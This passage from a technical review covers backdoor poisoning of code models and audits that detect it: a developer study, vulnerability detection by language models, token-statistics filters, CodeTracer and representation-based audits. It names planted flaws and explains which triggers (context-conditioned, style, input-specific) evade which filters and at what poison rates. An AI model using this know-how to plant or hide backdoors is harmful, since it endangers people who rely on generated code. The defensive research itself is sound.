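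The same researchers then watched 30 professional developers from three companies at work. The developers had ten years' experience on average, and 12 were security specialists. Ten used a poisoned tool that completes code as the programmer types, ten used a poisoned tool that writes code from a description in English, and ten had no AI tool. All of them could search the web. Nobody told them that the tools were poisoned or that the study was about security. They had to encrypt social security numbers, look up students in a database and find the network address of a website.

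The table shows how many developers in each group wrote code with each flaw. The number in brackets is how many of them took the flaw from the tool's planted suggestion. One developer without a tool failed to finish the encryption task.

| Flaw | Completion tool | Generation tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant encryption key | 8 of 10 (4) | 10 of 10 (9) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 3 of 10 (3) | 8 of 10 (8) | 1 of 9 |
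| SQL injection | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 (9) | 9 of 10 |
| Command injection | 5 of 10 (3) | 7 of 10 (7) | 2 of 10 |

Developers using the generation tool accepted the planted flaw on 33 of 40 occasions. Most skimmed the code for its logic, ran it, and moved on if the output was right. Developers using the completion tool accepted the flaw on 13 of 40 occasions. The number was lower because many of them pasted in complete snippets from web pages, which the tool didn't respond to with a suggestion, and not because they reviewed code better. One security specialist chose a sound encryption mode, but then accepted the tool's suggestion of a weak one while fixing an unrelated error.

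Security expertise made little difference. None of the eight security specialists who had a tool used a secure key, while two of the other 12 developers did. One specialist blamed the rush to finish. These groups are too small to show that security training doesn't help, and Oh and colleagues caution that some of the specialists did not know the encryption problems well.

The experiment also lacked a group with a clean assistant. The difference between developers who used the generation tool and those who had no tool therefore combines the effect of the poison with the effect of having any assistant, and two earlier studies that Oh and colleagues cite disagree about whether ordinary assistants make code less secure. For SQL injection, there was no difference. The 33 acceptances still show how rarely these developers noticed a planted flaw, because that count doesn't depend on a comparison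 between groups.

People can miss security flaws even when they know that security matters. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers worked on security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, knowing that the researchers would assess the security of their code. Nobody produced a fully secure solution in either condition, and many didn't realise that their code was insecure. However, Copilot was not poisoned, and the developers were writing code rather than auditing it. Someone whose whole job is to look for flaws in a dataset, with time to do it, might miss fewer, but neither study tested that.

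### Language models as readers

Language models are now much better at recognising vulnerable code than they were when most of the published attacks appeared. Yan, Arora and colleagues tested three of OpenAI's models on 300 snippets of vulnerable Python covering 15 kinds of flaw. Half the snippets came from a procedure meant to defeat static analysers and half from one meant to defeat GPT-4 as well. In the easier of two tests, the researchers named the flaw and asked whether the snippet contained it. In the harder test, the model received only the code and could name up to three flaws. GPT-4 recognised 36% of the first set and 12% of the second in the harder test. GPT-5 mini recognised 94.67% of both, and GPT-5.4, the newest of the three, recognised 91.33% and 88.67%.

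| Snippets missed, out of 150 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against static analysers, flaw not named | 96 (64%) | 8 (5.3%) | 13 (8.7%) |
| Against static analysers, flaw named | 49 (32.7%) | 0 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Against GPT-4, flaw not named | 132 (88%) | 8 (5.3%) | 17 (11.3%) |
| Against GPT-4, flaw named | 116 (77.3%) | 3 (2%) | 0 |

GPT-4 scores low on the second set partly because the procedure that produced the set used GPT-4 as the detector to evade. The code was not tuned to evade the newer models. Yan, Arora and colleagues also had GPT-5 write vulnerable code to evade GPT-5, and used that code in one further attack, but the benchmark includes no such code. Its miss rates for the newer models therefore apply to an attacker whose tools are a model generation behind the defender's.

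The averages hide large differences between flaws. When GPT-5 mini wasn't told which flaw to look for, it missed only eight snippets in the first set, but six of those were among the ten with the unsafe template call. GPT-5.4 caught all ten of these but missed seven of the ten snippets in which a program listens on all network interfaces. GPT-5 mini missed one of those. GPT-5 mini also found all 20 snippets with disabled certificate checking across the two sets, while GPT-5.4 missed one in the first set and four in the second.

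An attacker needs only one flaw that the reader tends to miss. If a filter had GPT-5 mini's average recall, the attacker would have to plant about 19 times as much poison to get the same amount through as with no filter. At the model's 40% recall for the unsafe template call, the attacker would need only about 1.7 times as much. Ten snippets from a single procedure are too few for a reliable rate, but the two models' weak spots differed enough that it makes sense for a trainer to use both and discard anything either one flags.

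Doing so would also combine both models' false alarms, which the benchmark doesn't measure because every snippet in it is vulnerable. A model that answered "yes" to every question would get a perfect score on the easier test, and one that habitually names three flaws has three chances to be right on the harder test. GPT-5 mini may be good at telling vulnerable code from safe code, or it may just flag code too readily. The difference would matter a great deal on a dataset with 4,000 clean files for every poisoned one.

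The same researchers' work on CodeScan, their scanner for finished models, provides some evidence on false alarms. As a comparison, they had GPT-5 mini directly read the output of 27 clean models, nine for each of three flaws. It wrongly flagged two of the nine models checked for disabled certificate checking, one of the nine for listening on all interfaces and none for the template call. One mistaken reading was enough to flag a model, and a scan could involve hundreds of readings, so the error rate per reading must have been far lower than these figures suggest. Some of CodeScan's own mistakes occurred when the language model analysing the code took broken or incomplete code for a real vulnerability, and training data cut into fragments is likely to contain a lot of such code.

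Cost is less of an obstacle for language models than for human reviewers. Yan, Arora and colleagues' bills for GPT-5 mini work out at about $0.27 to $1.50 per million tokens. At those rates, reading 80,000 files averaging 1,000 tokens each would cost roughly $20 to $120. Reading a pretraining corpus of 100 billion tokens, the size Hu and colleagues used, would cost $27,000 to $150,000, and the corpora of the largest models are far bigger. Asking about each of 15 flaws separately, as in the easier test, would multiply the cost by about 15. This looks affordable for fine-tuning data, but for pretraining data a trainer might run a cheap analyser first and send only part of the corpus to a language model.

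### When the harm depends on context

A context-conditioned trigger does not necessarily make the poison harder to recognise in the training code. The weak encryption mode that Schuster and colleagues planted for one chosen project is a poor choice in almost any project. Someone who recognised it could prevent the attack by deleting the poisoned files, even without knowing which project was the target. However, the deletion would not tell the trainer who the intended victim was.

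Reading samples one at a time seldom reveals the condition that triggers a backdoor. Suppose a dataset teaches a model to turn off certificate checks only in one company's code. Some files turn the check off and others leave it on, but no single file shows that the company's name makes the difference. To find that out, the defender would have to group the files by company and compare how often the flaw occurs. If 20 of one company's 40 files turn off the check, against 1% elsewhere, the pattern is obvious. Without the grouping, those 20 files are hard to spot among hundreds of unpoisoned examples. The defender doesn't know in advance whether to group by company, date, topic or something else, and if they try enough groupings, some will look odd by chance.

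Code that is harmful only in some settings is a more serious problem for this method. The same line turning off the certificate check is reasonable in a test on a laptop and dangerous in a program that handles payments. MD5, an old method of computing a short fingerprint of a file, is good enough to detect accidental damage but unsuitable for storing passwords. A reader who sees ten lines with no hint of their purpose can only flag every such case or none. Given the whole repository, a person or a language model could often work out the purpose, though each sample would take more work. A pattern rule like Bandit's would still give the same warning.

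None of the miss rates for human or language-model readers applies directly to these cases. The three engineers looked for fixed, grammar and input-specific triggers. The 300 snippets tested whether a model can recognise code that is unconditionally flawed, and they didn't include the same line in both a harmless and a harmful setting. Improta's test of Semgrep comes closest, because in triggerless poisoning, whether the model writes unsafe code depends on the subject of the request. But the planted code was insecure in itself, so the test doesn't show how well an analyser would handle a line that is dangerous in one repository and harmless in another.

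## Auditing a dataset by the statistics of its text

A statistical audit looks for text that doesn't fit the rest of the dataset, so it doesn't require the knowledge of software security that a person needs to recognise flaws by reading the code. It relies on poisoned samples containing something rare, out of place, or too closely tied to one label (the answer the model should learn for that sample). Many fixed triggers fit this description because attackers want a condition that seldom occurs by accident.

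### Perplexity and the odd word out

Most of these audits measure how surprising a piece of code is. A language model gives every token a probability based on the tokens before it. If a text has *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Suppose a programmer wrote `return total;` and an attacker renamed the variable `total_rb`. The table uses invented probabilities to keep the arithmetic simple.

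| Tokens | Probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| `return` `total` `_rb` `;` | 1/2, 1/4, 1/64, 1/8 | 4,096^(1/4) = 8 |
| The same without `_rb` | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 64^(1/3) = 4 |
| The same without `total` | 1/2, 1/128, 1/8 | 2,048^(1/3) ≈ 12.7 |

Deleting the attacker's `_rb` halves the perplexity, while deleting the programmer's `total` raises it. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to defend models of ordinary language. It computes the perplexity *p*₀ of a whole sentence, then removes each word in turn and computes the perplexity *p*ᵢ of what remains. The word's suspicion score is *p*₀ − *p*ᵢ, which is 4 for `_rb` and about −4.7 for `total`. ONION treats words that score above a threshold as likely triggers and removes them before the input reaches the model.

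ONION works badly on code. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, used it to filter training data, with CodeLlama-7B as the language model. Across 20 tests, its recall ranged from 7% to 49% and its false-positive rate from 34% to 86%. On average, it flagged 32% of the poisoned samples and 71% of the clean ones.

The method goes wrong in one of their examples, where they planted a dead `if` statement in a short C function and scored every token. Ordinary tokens such as `static` and `uint8_t` scored above zero, while every token in the planted statement scored below zero. Removing one token from a statement usually breaks it, which is probably why deleting the planted tokens made the code look less natural.

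### Adding up scores across a dataset

Sun and colleagues' own method, KillBadCode, keeps the idea of deleting one token at a time but judges each token by its effect on the whole dataset:

1. Train a small language model on about 2,000 clean code snippets.
2. Take each snippet in the suspect dataset, delete one token at a time, and record how far the cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) falls. Ignore deletions that raise it.
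3. Add up the falls for each token over all the snippets.
4. Delete every sample that contains any of the ten tokens with the highest totals.

Adding up each token's scores across the dataset helps because a trigger has to recur for the model to learn it, while a harmless unusual token rarely recurs. In one snippet, the harmless token `hex` scored higher than the trigger `rb`, but `rb` had a far higher total over the whole dataset. The method deletes whole samples because removing only the trigger would leave the attacker's wrong answer in the training data.

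The first step uses a 4-gram model, a very old technique that estimates the probability of a token by counting how often it followed the previous three tokens. It outperformed much larger neural networks on one poisoned dataset, with 100% recall and a false-positive rate of 3.81%. CodeLlama also had 100% recall but flagged 92.87% of the clean samples, and CodeBERT, a smaller neural model, had 59.87% recall and flagged 65.24%. Sun and colleagues argue that a neural network can use the rest of the snippet to make its predictions, so one strange token barely affects them. A 4-gram model lacks that wider context, so a token it has never seen, such as `rb`, affects its predictions more.

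KillBadCode had 100% recall in all 20 combinations of five kinds of trigger and four tasks: defect detection, clone detection, code search and code repair. Every trigger was a fixed string, a choice from a short list, generated from a grammar or a renamed variable. The reported average false-positive rate is 8.30%, but the 20 individual rates average 6.8%.

One result is hard to reconcile with perfect recall. In the repair task, the payload was a malicious function that an unpoisoned model never wrote. After KillBadCode cleaned a dataset whose trigger was one of five tokens, a model trained on the remaining data still wrote the function for 15.18% of triggered inputs. The model could hardly have learned the function from clean data, so either some poisoned examples remained or the recall and the 15.18% come from different runs.

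The poisoning rate was also high, at 1% of the data in the main tests and between 1% and 50% in a separate test of different rates. The rate in Gao and colleagues' dataset is 40 times lower than that minimum. At such a rate, far fewer snippets, relative to the clean code, would add to the trigger's total score, while harmless tokens would accumulate scores as before. If the trigger then dropped out of the top ten, the method would miss nearly every poisoned sample.

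The 2,000 reference snippets must also be clean. When Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness*, poisoned ten of them (0.5%), recall fell from 100% to 0.11%. But the reference code can come from a different collection, so a defender could use an old, well-studied one. Recall also depends on how the software splits code into tokens. When Sun and colleagues switched from CodeLlama's tokeniser to CodeBERT's, which cuts code into larger pieces, average recall on the defect-finding task fell from 100% to 8.37%.

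### Fewer unnecessary deletions

KillBadCode always picks ten tokens, even when only one is the trigger, so it also deletes the clean samples that contain the other nine. Yuan and colleagues' extension, DetBadCode, adds two checks to delete fewer clean samples.

The first check compares how often each suspicious token occurs with each label. In a defect-finding dataset, label 1 might mean that a snippet is defective and label 0 that it is not. For a token *t*, DetBadCode computes

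log(*P*(*t* | 0) / *P*(*t* | 1))

where *P*(*t* | 0) is the token's frequency in samples with label 0. If `rb` makes up 0.2% of the tokens in samples marked sound and 0.01% in samples marked defective, the ratio is 20 and its natural logarithm is about 3. A token that is equally common in both groups gets zero. DetBadCode combines this score with a measure of how much the two distributions differ overall, and drops any token whose bias is less than three standard deviations from normal.

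In the second check, DetBadCode removes the suspicious token from a sample and tests whether the code still parses and compiles, and whether the affected name keeps its meaning. For example, removing `_rb` from `get_credential_rb` leaves a meaningful name, so the token looks like an addition and DetBadCode discards the sample. It keeps a sample if none of its suspicious tokens can be removed this way.

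Yuan and colleagues tried the two checks on the three kinds of trigger that had caused the most false positives. Recall stayed at 100% throughout. The table shows the false-positive rates, averaged over the four tasks.

| Trigger | KillBadCode | DetBadCode |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed token added to a name | 2.0% | Not retested |
| One of five tokens added to a name | 5.0% | 2.1% |
| Fixed piece of dead code | 2.6% | Not retested |
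| Dead code generated by a grammar | 8.7% | 3.1% |
| Renamed variable | 15.8% | 10.6% |

For the three retested triggers together, the average false-positive rate fell from 9.8% to 5.3%. Yuan and colleagues' headline figures for DetBadCode are 100% average recall and an 8.30% false-positive rate over 20 scenarios, but these repeat KillBadCode's results from before the new checks were added. In the duplicate-code task, the label comparison alone cut the false-positive rate from 13.3% to 7.1%, while the removal check alone cut it only to 12.5%.

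That is a drawback for code completion, because completion data has no labels of this kind. The model learns to predict the code that comes next. A defender could compare samples that contain a particular unsafe call with samples that don't, but would first need to know which call to suspect.

Triggers that fit the surrounding code are harder to detect. When a language model wrote such triggers for the defect-finding task, DetBadCode had a recall of 94.22% and a false-positive rate of 23.52%. By the earlier formula, the attacker would have to plant about 17 times as many samples for the same number to remain after filtering. The trainer would also lose almost a quarter of the clean data. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) reports an independent test in which KillBadCode caught every sample with a fixed or grammar trigger in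 most datasets, but did less well against triggers that vary with each input.

### 250 poisoned files in a million

Suppose that a dataset of a million files contains 250 poisoned ones, or one in 4,000, the same rate as in Gao and colleagues' dataset. An audit with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 8.3% would flag all 250 poisoned files along with about 83,000 clean ones, so one flagged file in 333 would be poisoned. DetBadCode's false-positive rate of 5.3% would still produce about 53,000 false positives. For half of the flagged files to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.025%.

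Sun and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 3.81% and a precision (the share of flagged samples that are poisoned) of 96.42% for the 4-gram model. But with 1% of the samples poisoned, as in their experiments, precision would be about 21%. A precision of 96% would be about right if the dataset had equal numbers of poisoned and clean samples.

If the trainer deletes whatever the audit flags, losing 83,000 files out of a million may not matter much. Models trained on data that KillBadCode had cleaned were almost as accurate as before. Their average accuracy in finding defects fell from 61.90% to 61.65%. But the deleted files are not a random sample, because the method removes every file that contains one of ten tokens. If one of those tokens belongs to an uncommon library, the model may never see that library, and average accuracy would hardly change.

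An investigator who wants to find the attacker has a harder task, because the filter flags about as many files as Gao and colleagues' whole dataset contains. Checking them with a language model would be cheap, but at the prices and file length assumed earlier, checking the entire million would cost $270 to $1,500, so a statistical filter saves little money on a dataset of this size. It would save more on a pretraining corpus, and samples that both methods flag would be a sensible place to start.

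Partial filtering may have very little effect. *SafeTune* (2026), a defence for models that write hardware designs, filters training samples by their meaning and structure. On its own, this filter lowered the attack success rate from 94% to 91% in Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and from 96% to 94% in CodeLlama-13B.

### Working back from a bad completion

The search for poisoned files becomes much easier once someone has seen the model write unsafe code. Gao and colleagues built CodeTracer for this situation. It starts from one reported completion and its prompt, and looks for the fine-tuning files that led the model to write that completion.

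First, a language model (GPT-4.1 by default) writes a "fingerprint" of the completion, a structured description that names the flaw and explains in plain words why it is dangerous. It also includes the unsafe snippet, a standard form of the code, and other ways of writing it. For the unsafe template call, the standard form might be `Template(untrusted_input).render()`.

CodeTracer then narrows the search. It splits every training file into functions and uses UniXcoder to turn each function, and the unsafe snippet, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Code with similar content should get similar embeddings. A file's score is the similarity between the snippet and the closest function in the file:

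score(*file*) = max over functions *d*ᵢ of sim(*snippet*, *d*ᵢ)

The maximum works better than an average because the poison may be a small part of a long file. If one function has a similarity of 0.9 and 29 others each have 0.2, the average is 0.22, but the maximum is 0.9. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files with the highest scores.

Finally, the language model compares each of the 500 files with the fingerprint and classifies the file as containing the same unsafe behaviour or not. The whole process took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33 per reported completion.

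Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer on ten attacks. Eight were published attacks, and they tried each with three flaws: the unsafe template call, disabled certificate checking and listening on all network interfaces. The other two were new attacks aimed at CodeTracer, and they tried these only with the template call. Each published attack used 20 poisoned files, except TrojanPuzzle, which used 140.

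| Test | Poisoned files missed |
|---|---|
| Eight published attacks, three flaws | 0–3% |
| Attack aimed at the narrowing step | 5% |
| Attack aimed at the final comparison | 2% |
| Eight attacks, keeping 250 files instead of 500 | 5–9% |
| Eight attacks, 8 million clean files instead of 80,000 | 0–2% |

The last two rows also cover only the template call. Ten other tracing methods missed between 17% and 100% of the poisoned files in the main test. Gao and colleagues deleted the files that CodeTracer identified and then retrained the model. The attack success rate, which had ranged from 17% to 89%, fell to 3% or less in every case.

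CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 of the 80,000 clean files. That is less than 0.1%, whereas a false-positive rate of 8.3% would mean more than 6,600 files. But whenever there were 20 poisoned files, CodeTracer flagged more clean files than poisoned ones. Programmers may have accidentally introduced the flaw into some of these clean files, since the final question is whether a file contains the flaw, not whether anyone planted it. An investigator could check 60 to 90 files by hand in a day.

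The report of a bad completion seems to explain most of the difference in how many poisoned files each method misses. In the template-call tests, a language model without such a report missed 62% to 89% of the poisoned files, and CodeQL missed 47% to 100%. When Gao and colleagues left out the fingerprint, CodeTracer missed 31% to 51%.

But the provider gets that report only after the backdoor has been triggered and a user has noticed the unsafe line. Gao and colleagues prompted the backdoored models until they had 100 malicious completions, so their experiments didn't depend on users noticing the malicious code. The developers in Oh and colleagues' study rarely noticed planted flaws, so many reports might come only after a break-in.

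Reports can also be misleading. Gao and colleagues assume that users are honest, and suggest that a person review reports in case someone has made one up. They also leave aside bad completions that have nothing to do with poisoning. If a user reported an ordinary mistake, CodeTracer would presumably return ordinary files with the same mistake, and the investigator would have to work out that no attack had taken place. One report can also implicate at most 500 files, a tiny fraction of the half a million poisoned documents in an attack like Hu and colleagues'.

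### When every token is ordinary

A context-conditioned trigger may leave nothing rare to find. For example, if a backdoor activates in Linux kernel code, the poisoned samples can be ordinary kernel files with the usual calls, such as `kfree`. Deleting one of those calls would usually make the code less natural. An unusual payload might still reveal the sample, but a payload such as `verify=False` is common in public code.

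Sun and colleagues argue that natural triggers don't work well. The token `get` occurs in 61.48% of the samples in their Python dataset, so it appears with many different answers and a model has trouble associating it with any one of them. In the code-search task, the trigger `rb` moved the attacker's snippets to the top 5% of the results on average, while `get` left them around the middle. This is good evidence that single common tokens make weak triggers, but it doesn't rule out using a context made up of many common tokens, such as the kernel code in Mada's experiment.

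Even an audit that found a token typical of the context would be of limited use. Suppose that 40,000 files in a million come from the kernel and 250 of those are poisoned. A fixed trigger such as `rb` might appear in the 250 files and hardly anywhere else, so deleting every file that contains it would remove few clean files. The token `kfree` might appear in most of the 40,000, so deleting every file that contains it would remove most of the kernel code. Comparing word counts with a clean dataset would not help much either, because 250 extra files would make kernel vocabulary only about 0.6% more common. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which included a word-count filter of this kind among six defences, found that data poisoning can survive data-level defences.

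Neither KillBadCode nor DetBadCode has a published miss rate for a context-conditioned trigger. Yuan and colleagues expect DetBadCode to be less effective when the trigger is a coding style or a systematic rewriting of the code, and they say it isn't suited to triggers in comments. It is therefore also unsuited to some fixed triggers, including the comment sentence in the Flask example. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a backdoor in code models that responds to the formatting style of the surrounding code, but the defences it lists do not include an audit of the training text.

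The closest measurements come from natural language rather than code. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), a backdoor triggered by emotional style still succeeded on 98% to 100% of triggered inputs after ONION had filtered them. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) found that text with a style trigger had much lower perplexity than text with an inserted word or sentence, and in some cases lower than clean text. These results are evidence against relying on perplexity alone to filter data, although a writing style is a different kind of trigger from a repository or a date.

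CodeTracer is more promising because it searches for the payload and doesn't require knowing the trigger. If a backdoor made the model write the unsafe template call only in one company's repository, a single report from that company could lead to the poisoned files. Gao and colleagues haven't tested this case. Their default trigger was a fixed piece of text, and the alternatives they tried were pieces of code. Like other methods that inspect code, CodeTracer would have trouble with a line that is dangerous only in some settings.

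## Auditing a dataset by how a model represents each sample

Counting tokens can't show that a dataset connects Linux kernel code with a disabled certificate check, because every token is ordinary. A neural network trained on the data may combine those tokens into an internal signal that stands out more. Two widely used audits, spectral signatures and activation clustering, therefore involve training a model on the suspect dataset and examining its activations for each training sample. Both rely on the model representing poisoned samples differently enough from clean ones for a simple calculation to separate them.

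Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give a reason to expect this. A trigger predicts the attacker's chosen answer very reliably, so training should strengthen the network's response to it. Unlike DetBadCode, neither audit needs a collection of trusted code, and unlike a probe on a finished model, neither needs labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. But the trainer has to train a model on possibly poisoned data before the audit, then retrain it on the samples the audit keeps.

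### Spectral signatures

The audit works on representation vectors. A sample's representation vector is the list of activations that the model produces for it at a chosen layer. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect dataset.
2. Run every training sample *x*ᵢ through the model and record its vector *R*(*x*ᵢ).
3. Compute the average vector *R̄* and subtract it from each sample's vector.
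4. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and compute its top right singular vector *v*, which is the direction in which the samples are most spread out.
5. Give each sample the score ((*R*(*x*ᵢ) − *R̄*) · *v*)², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
6. Remove the samples with the highest scores and retrain the model. A trainer who expects at most a share *ε* of the data to be poisoned removes 1.5*ε*.

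Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the dataset has four clean samples and one poisoned one. The average is (3, 3). Once the average is subtracted from each vector, the samples are most spread out along the diagonal, so *v* = (1, 1)/√2, and a sample now at (*a*, *b*) scores (*a* + *b*)²/2.

| Sample | Vector | Minus the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A | (3, 2) | (0, −1) | 0.5 |
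| Clean B | (2, 3) | (−1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Clean C | (2, 1) | (−1, −2) | 4.5 |
| Clean D | (1, 2) | (−2, −1) | 4.5 |
| Poisoned | (7, 7) | (4, 4) | 32 |

The poisoned sample has by far the highest score. But suppose the clean samples also differ a lot among themselves, perhaps because some are long and others short, and their vectors are (5, 0), (0, 5), (4, −1) and (−1, 4). The average is still (3, 3), but the samples now vary most along the other diagonal. Each clean sample scores 12.5 in that direction and the poisoned one scores 0, so the audit would discard clean code and keep the poisoned sample.

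Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found that one direction was often not enough for code, so they adapted the method to use the top *k* singular vectors. Their explanation is that a trigger made of code changes a program's structure and may affect many directions at once, whereas the image triggers in earlier work were single pixels or small shapes. With *k* = 2, the squared distances in the second example add up to 13 or 17 for the clean samples and 32 for the poisoned one, so the poisoned sample ranks highest again. (Their method takes the square root of the sum, which doesn't change the ranking.) They chose *k* = 10 as a compromise between computation and performance.

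Tran, Li and Mądry also prove that the original method works if the two groups are far enough apart. Let *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ be the average vectors of the clean and poisoned samples, and let *σ*² be an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. The condition is

‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₂‖² ≥ 6*σ*²/*ε*

The condition requires the averages to be about 11*σ* apart with 5% poison, and about 155*σ* apart at Gao and colleagues' rate of one poisoned file in 4,000. It is sufficient but not necessary, and the constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, so the audit may succeed at smaller distances. Rare poison is still hard to find because a few poisoned samples add little to the overall spread unless they are extremely far from the clean ones. The top direction will then probably reflect some harmless difference among the clean samples.

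The method was first tested on pictures, with very good results. Tran, Li and Mądry planted as few as 250 mislabelled pictures in one class of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 per class, and the network then misclassified more than 90% of the test pictures that had the trigger. After filtering and retraining, misclassification fell to within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The same calculation did not work on the raw pixels. Auditing each class separately also helped, because 250 pictures are about 5% of a class but only 0.5% of the dataset. A dataset for code generation can't be divided into such classes.

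A model's representations do not always separate poisoned samples from clean ones, even when the samples are images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested an audit that was given the poisoned class and could flag 135 images to find 100 poisoned ones. The audit found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half of them in the best case.

### Two clusters, with or without poison

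In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) take the activations of the last hidden layer and analyse the samples for each label separately. They first reduce the activation vectors to a few dimensions, because distances mean little in thousands of dimensions. They then run k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of groups so that each point is close to the centre of its group. They use two groups and treat the smaller one as suspect. In their tests on images and film reviews, k-means put the poisoned and clean samples in different groups more than 99% of the time.

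K-means returns two groups even when the dataset contains no poison. With the five samples in the table, it would put the poisoned one on its own. Without that sample, the other four form a small square, which k-means would split into two pairs. A trainer who always deleted the smaller group would lose clean data from every clean dataset.

To address this, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues proposed three ways to judge whether a group is poisoned. Comparing the groups' sizes takes the least compute. In their tests, clean data tended to split roughly in half, so a group is suspicious if it is smaller than the largest share an attacker could plausibly have poisoned. A trainer can also compute a silhouette score, which measures how well two groups fit the data. The check that takes the most compute is to train a new model without the suspect group and use it to classify those samples. If it mostly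 gives them a label other than the recorded one, the recorded labels are probably false.

The size check fails on code. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* tried clustering on models that summarise code or name functions, with 0.5% to 5% of the data poisoned. The smaller group usually held between a third and a half of all the samples, so its size did not indicate an attack. In one test, where 5% of the data contained a fixed trigger, the smaller group held 45.6% of the samples and none of the poison.

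With input-specific triggers on the same task, the smaller group held 48.3% of the data, and 9.4% of that group was poisoned. Deleting the group would have removed about 91% of the poisoned samples and about 46% of the clean ones. Schuster and colleagues tested clustering on GPT-2 and found similarly high recall, with a similarly large loss of clean data.

### Which activations to collect

In an image classifier, the obvious layer to examine is the one just before the answer. A model that reads a program and writes a sequence of words offers many more choices, and in 2020 Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi showed that the choice could determine whether the audit worked. They trained two kinds of model, now long outdated, to name Java functions. Seq2seq read code as a string of tokens, while code2seq read paths through its syntax tree. For each model they tried the output of the encoder (the part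 that reads the input) and the context vectors, which are weighted mixtures of the encoder's results that the model computes for each word it writes.

The table shows the share of poisoned samples that spectral signatures missed when the backdoor always produced the same wrong name.

| Model | Trigger | Poison | Missed, encoder output | Missed, context vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq | Fixed | 1% | 0.4% | 100% |
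| seq2seq | Fixed | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| seq2seq | Grammar | 1% | 96.1% | 100% |
| seq2seq | Grammar | 5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| code2seq | Fixed | 1% | 100% | 35.5% |
| code2seq | Fixed | 5% | 82.4% | 3.1% |
| code2seq | Grammar | 1% | 100% | 65.8% |
| code2seq | Grammar | 5% | 94.0% | 4.0% |

Encoder output worked better for seq2seq, and context vectors worked better for code2seq. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi explain that code2seq's encoder output is an average over all the paths in a program, which presumably dilutes the few that pass through the trigger. They could tell which representation was better only because they knew which samples were poisoned, which a trainer with a suspect dataset doesn't know.

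The backdoor often survived even when the audit found most of the poisoned samples. When 1% of code2seq's training data was poisoned with a fixed trigger, an audit using context vectors found almost two thirds of the poisoned samples, but removing them and retraining only lowered the attack success rate from 93.6% to 88.6%. With 5% poisoning and a grammar trigger, the audit missed just 4% of the poisoned samples, and the backdoor still worked on 31.6% of triggered inputs after retraining.

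### Settings that depend on the answer

Triggers that vary with each input seemed at first to defeat spectral signatures. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* poisoned 5% of the dataset, removed the same number of samples, and averaged the results over one, two and three singular vectors. In the code-summary task, the audit missed 98.6% of the samples with input-specific triggers, compared with about 5% of those with fixed or grammar triggers. In the function-naming task, it missed 70% of those with input-specific triggers. When only 0.5% of the data was poisoned, the audit missed every sample with even the simpler grammar triggers in both tasks.

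Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (October 2025) asked in *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?* whether researchers had simply been using poor settings. They tried 28 settings of the audit, varying the number of singular vectors (1 to 50), the model that supplied the vectors (CodeBERT or CodeT5) and the share of data removed (10% or 15%). They tested each setting on nine attacks on code summaries, retraining the model each time to see whether the backdoor survived. The 252 experiments took 1,260 hours on Nvidia A100 processors.

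The table gives the attack success rate after filtering, first with the usual ten singular vectors and then with the best setting found.

| Trigger | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0%, 0% | 98.3%, 28.1% | 100%, 42.1% |
| Grammar | 0%, 0% | 100%, 4.3% | 100%, 99.0% |
| Input-specific | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 39.0%, 13.7% |

Le and colleagues conclude that the usual setting was not optimal in six of the nine cases. The better setting lowered the attack success rate in only five of those six, because both settings stopped the attack completely in the sixth. One of the five reductions was from 100% to 99%, but the other four were large, especially for grammar triggers at 5%.

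These results also reverse the earlier ranking, since input-specific triggers were the easiest to stop. Le and colleagues think such triggers need more poisoned samples left in the data to work, so a filter can disable them even if it misses some samples. The two studies disagree widely even though both used code summaries and CodeBERT, which is a reason to distrust any single miss rate for this audit.

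The best number of singular vectors depended on how much of the data was poisoned. At 1% poison, settings with ten or more vectors left an average attack success rate of 10.8%, against 97.8% for settings with three or fewer. At 5% and 10%, fewer vectors did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error. A trainer doesn't know the poisoning rate, so Le and colleagues suggest looking for a suspiciously high test score, because a model easily predicts the attacker's fixed answer if the test data is poisoned too. In their experiments, 10% poison raised the score from 17.5 to about 25.6, but 1% raised it only to about 18, so this check would miss the low rates that a real attacker would probably use. It is therefore more practical to assume that poison is rare and use many vectors.

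Even that advice may not carry over to newer models. When Le and colleagues tried Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with 1% poison and 50 vectors, the fixed trigger still worked every time. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 50% for the grammar trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for the input-specific trigger. These round percentages suggest that very few triggered inputs remained to be tested, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

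### Code rewritten without changing what it does

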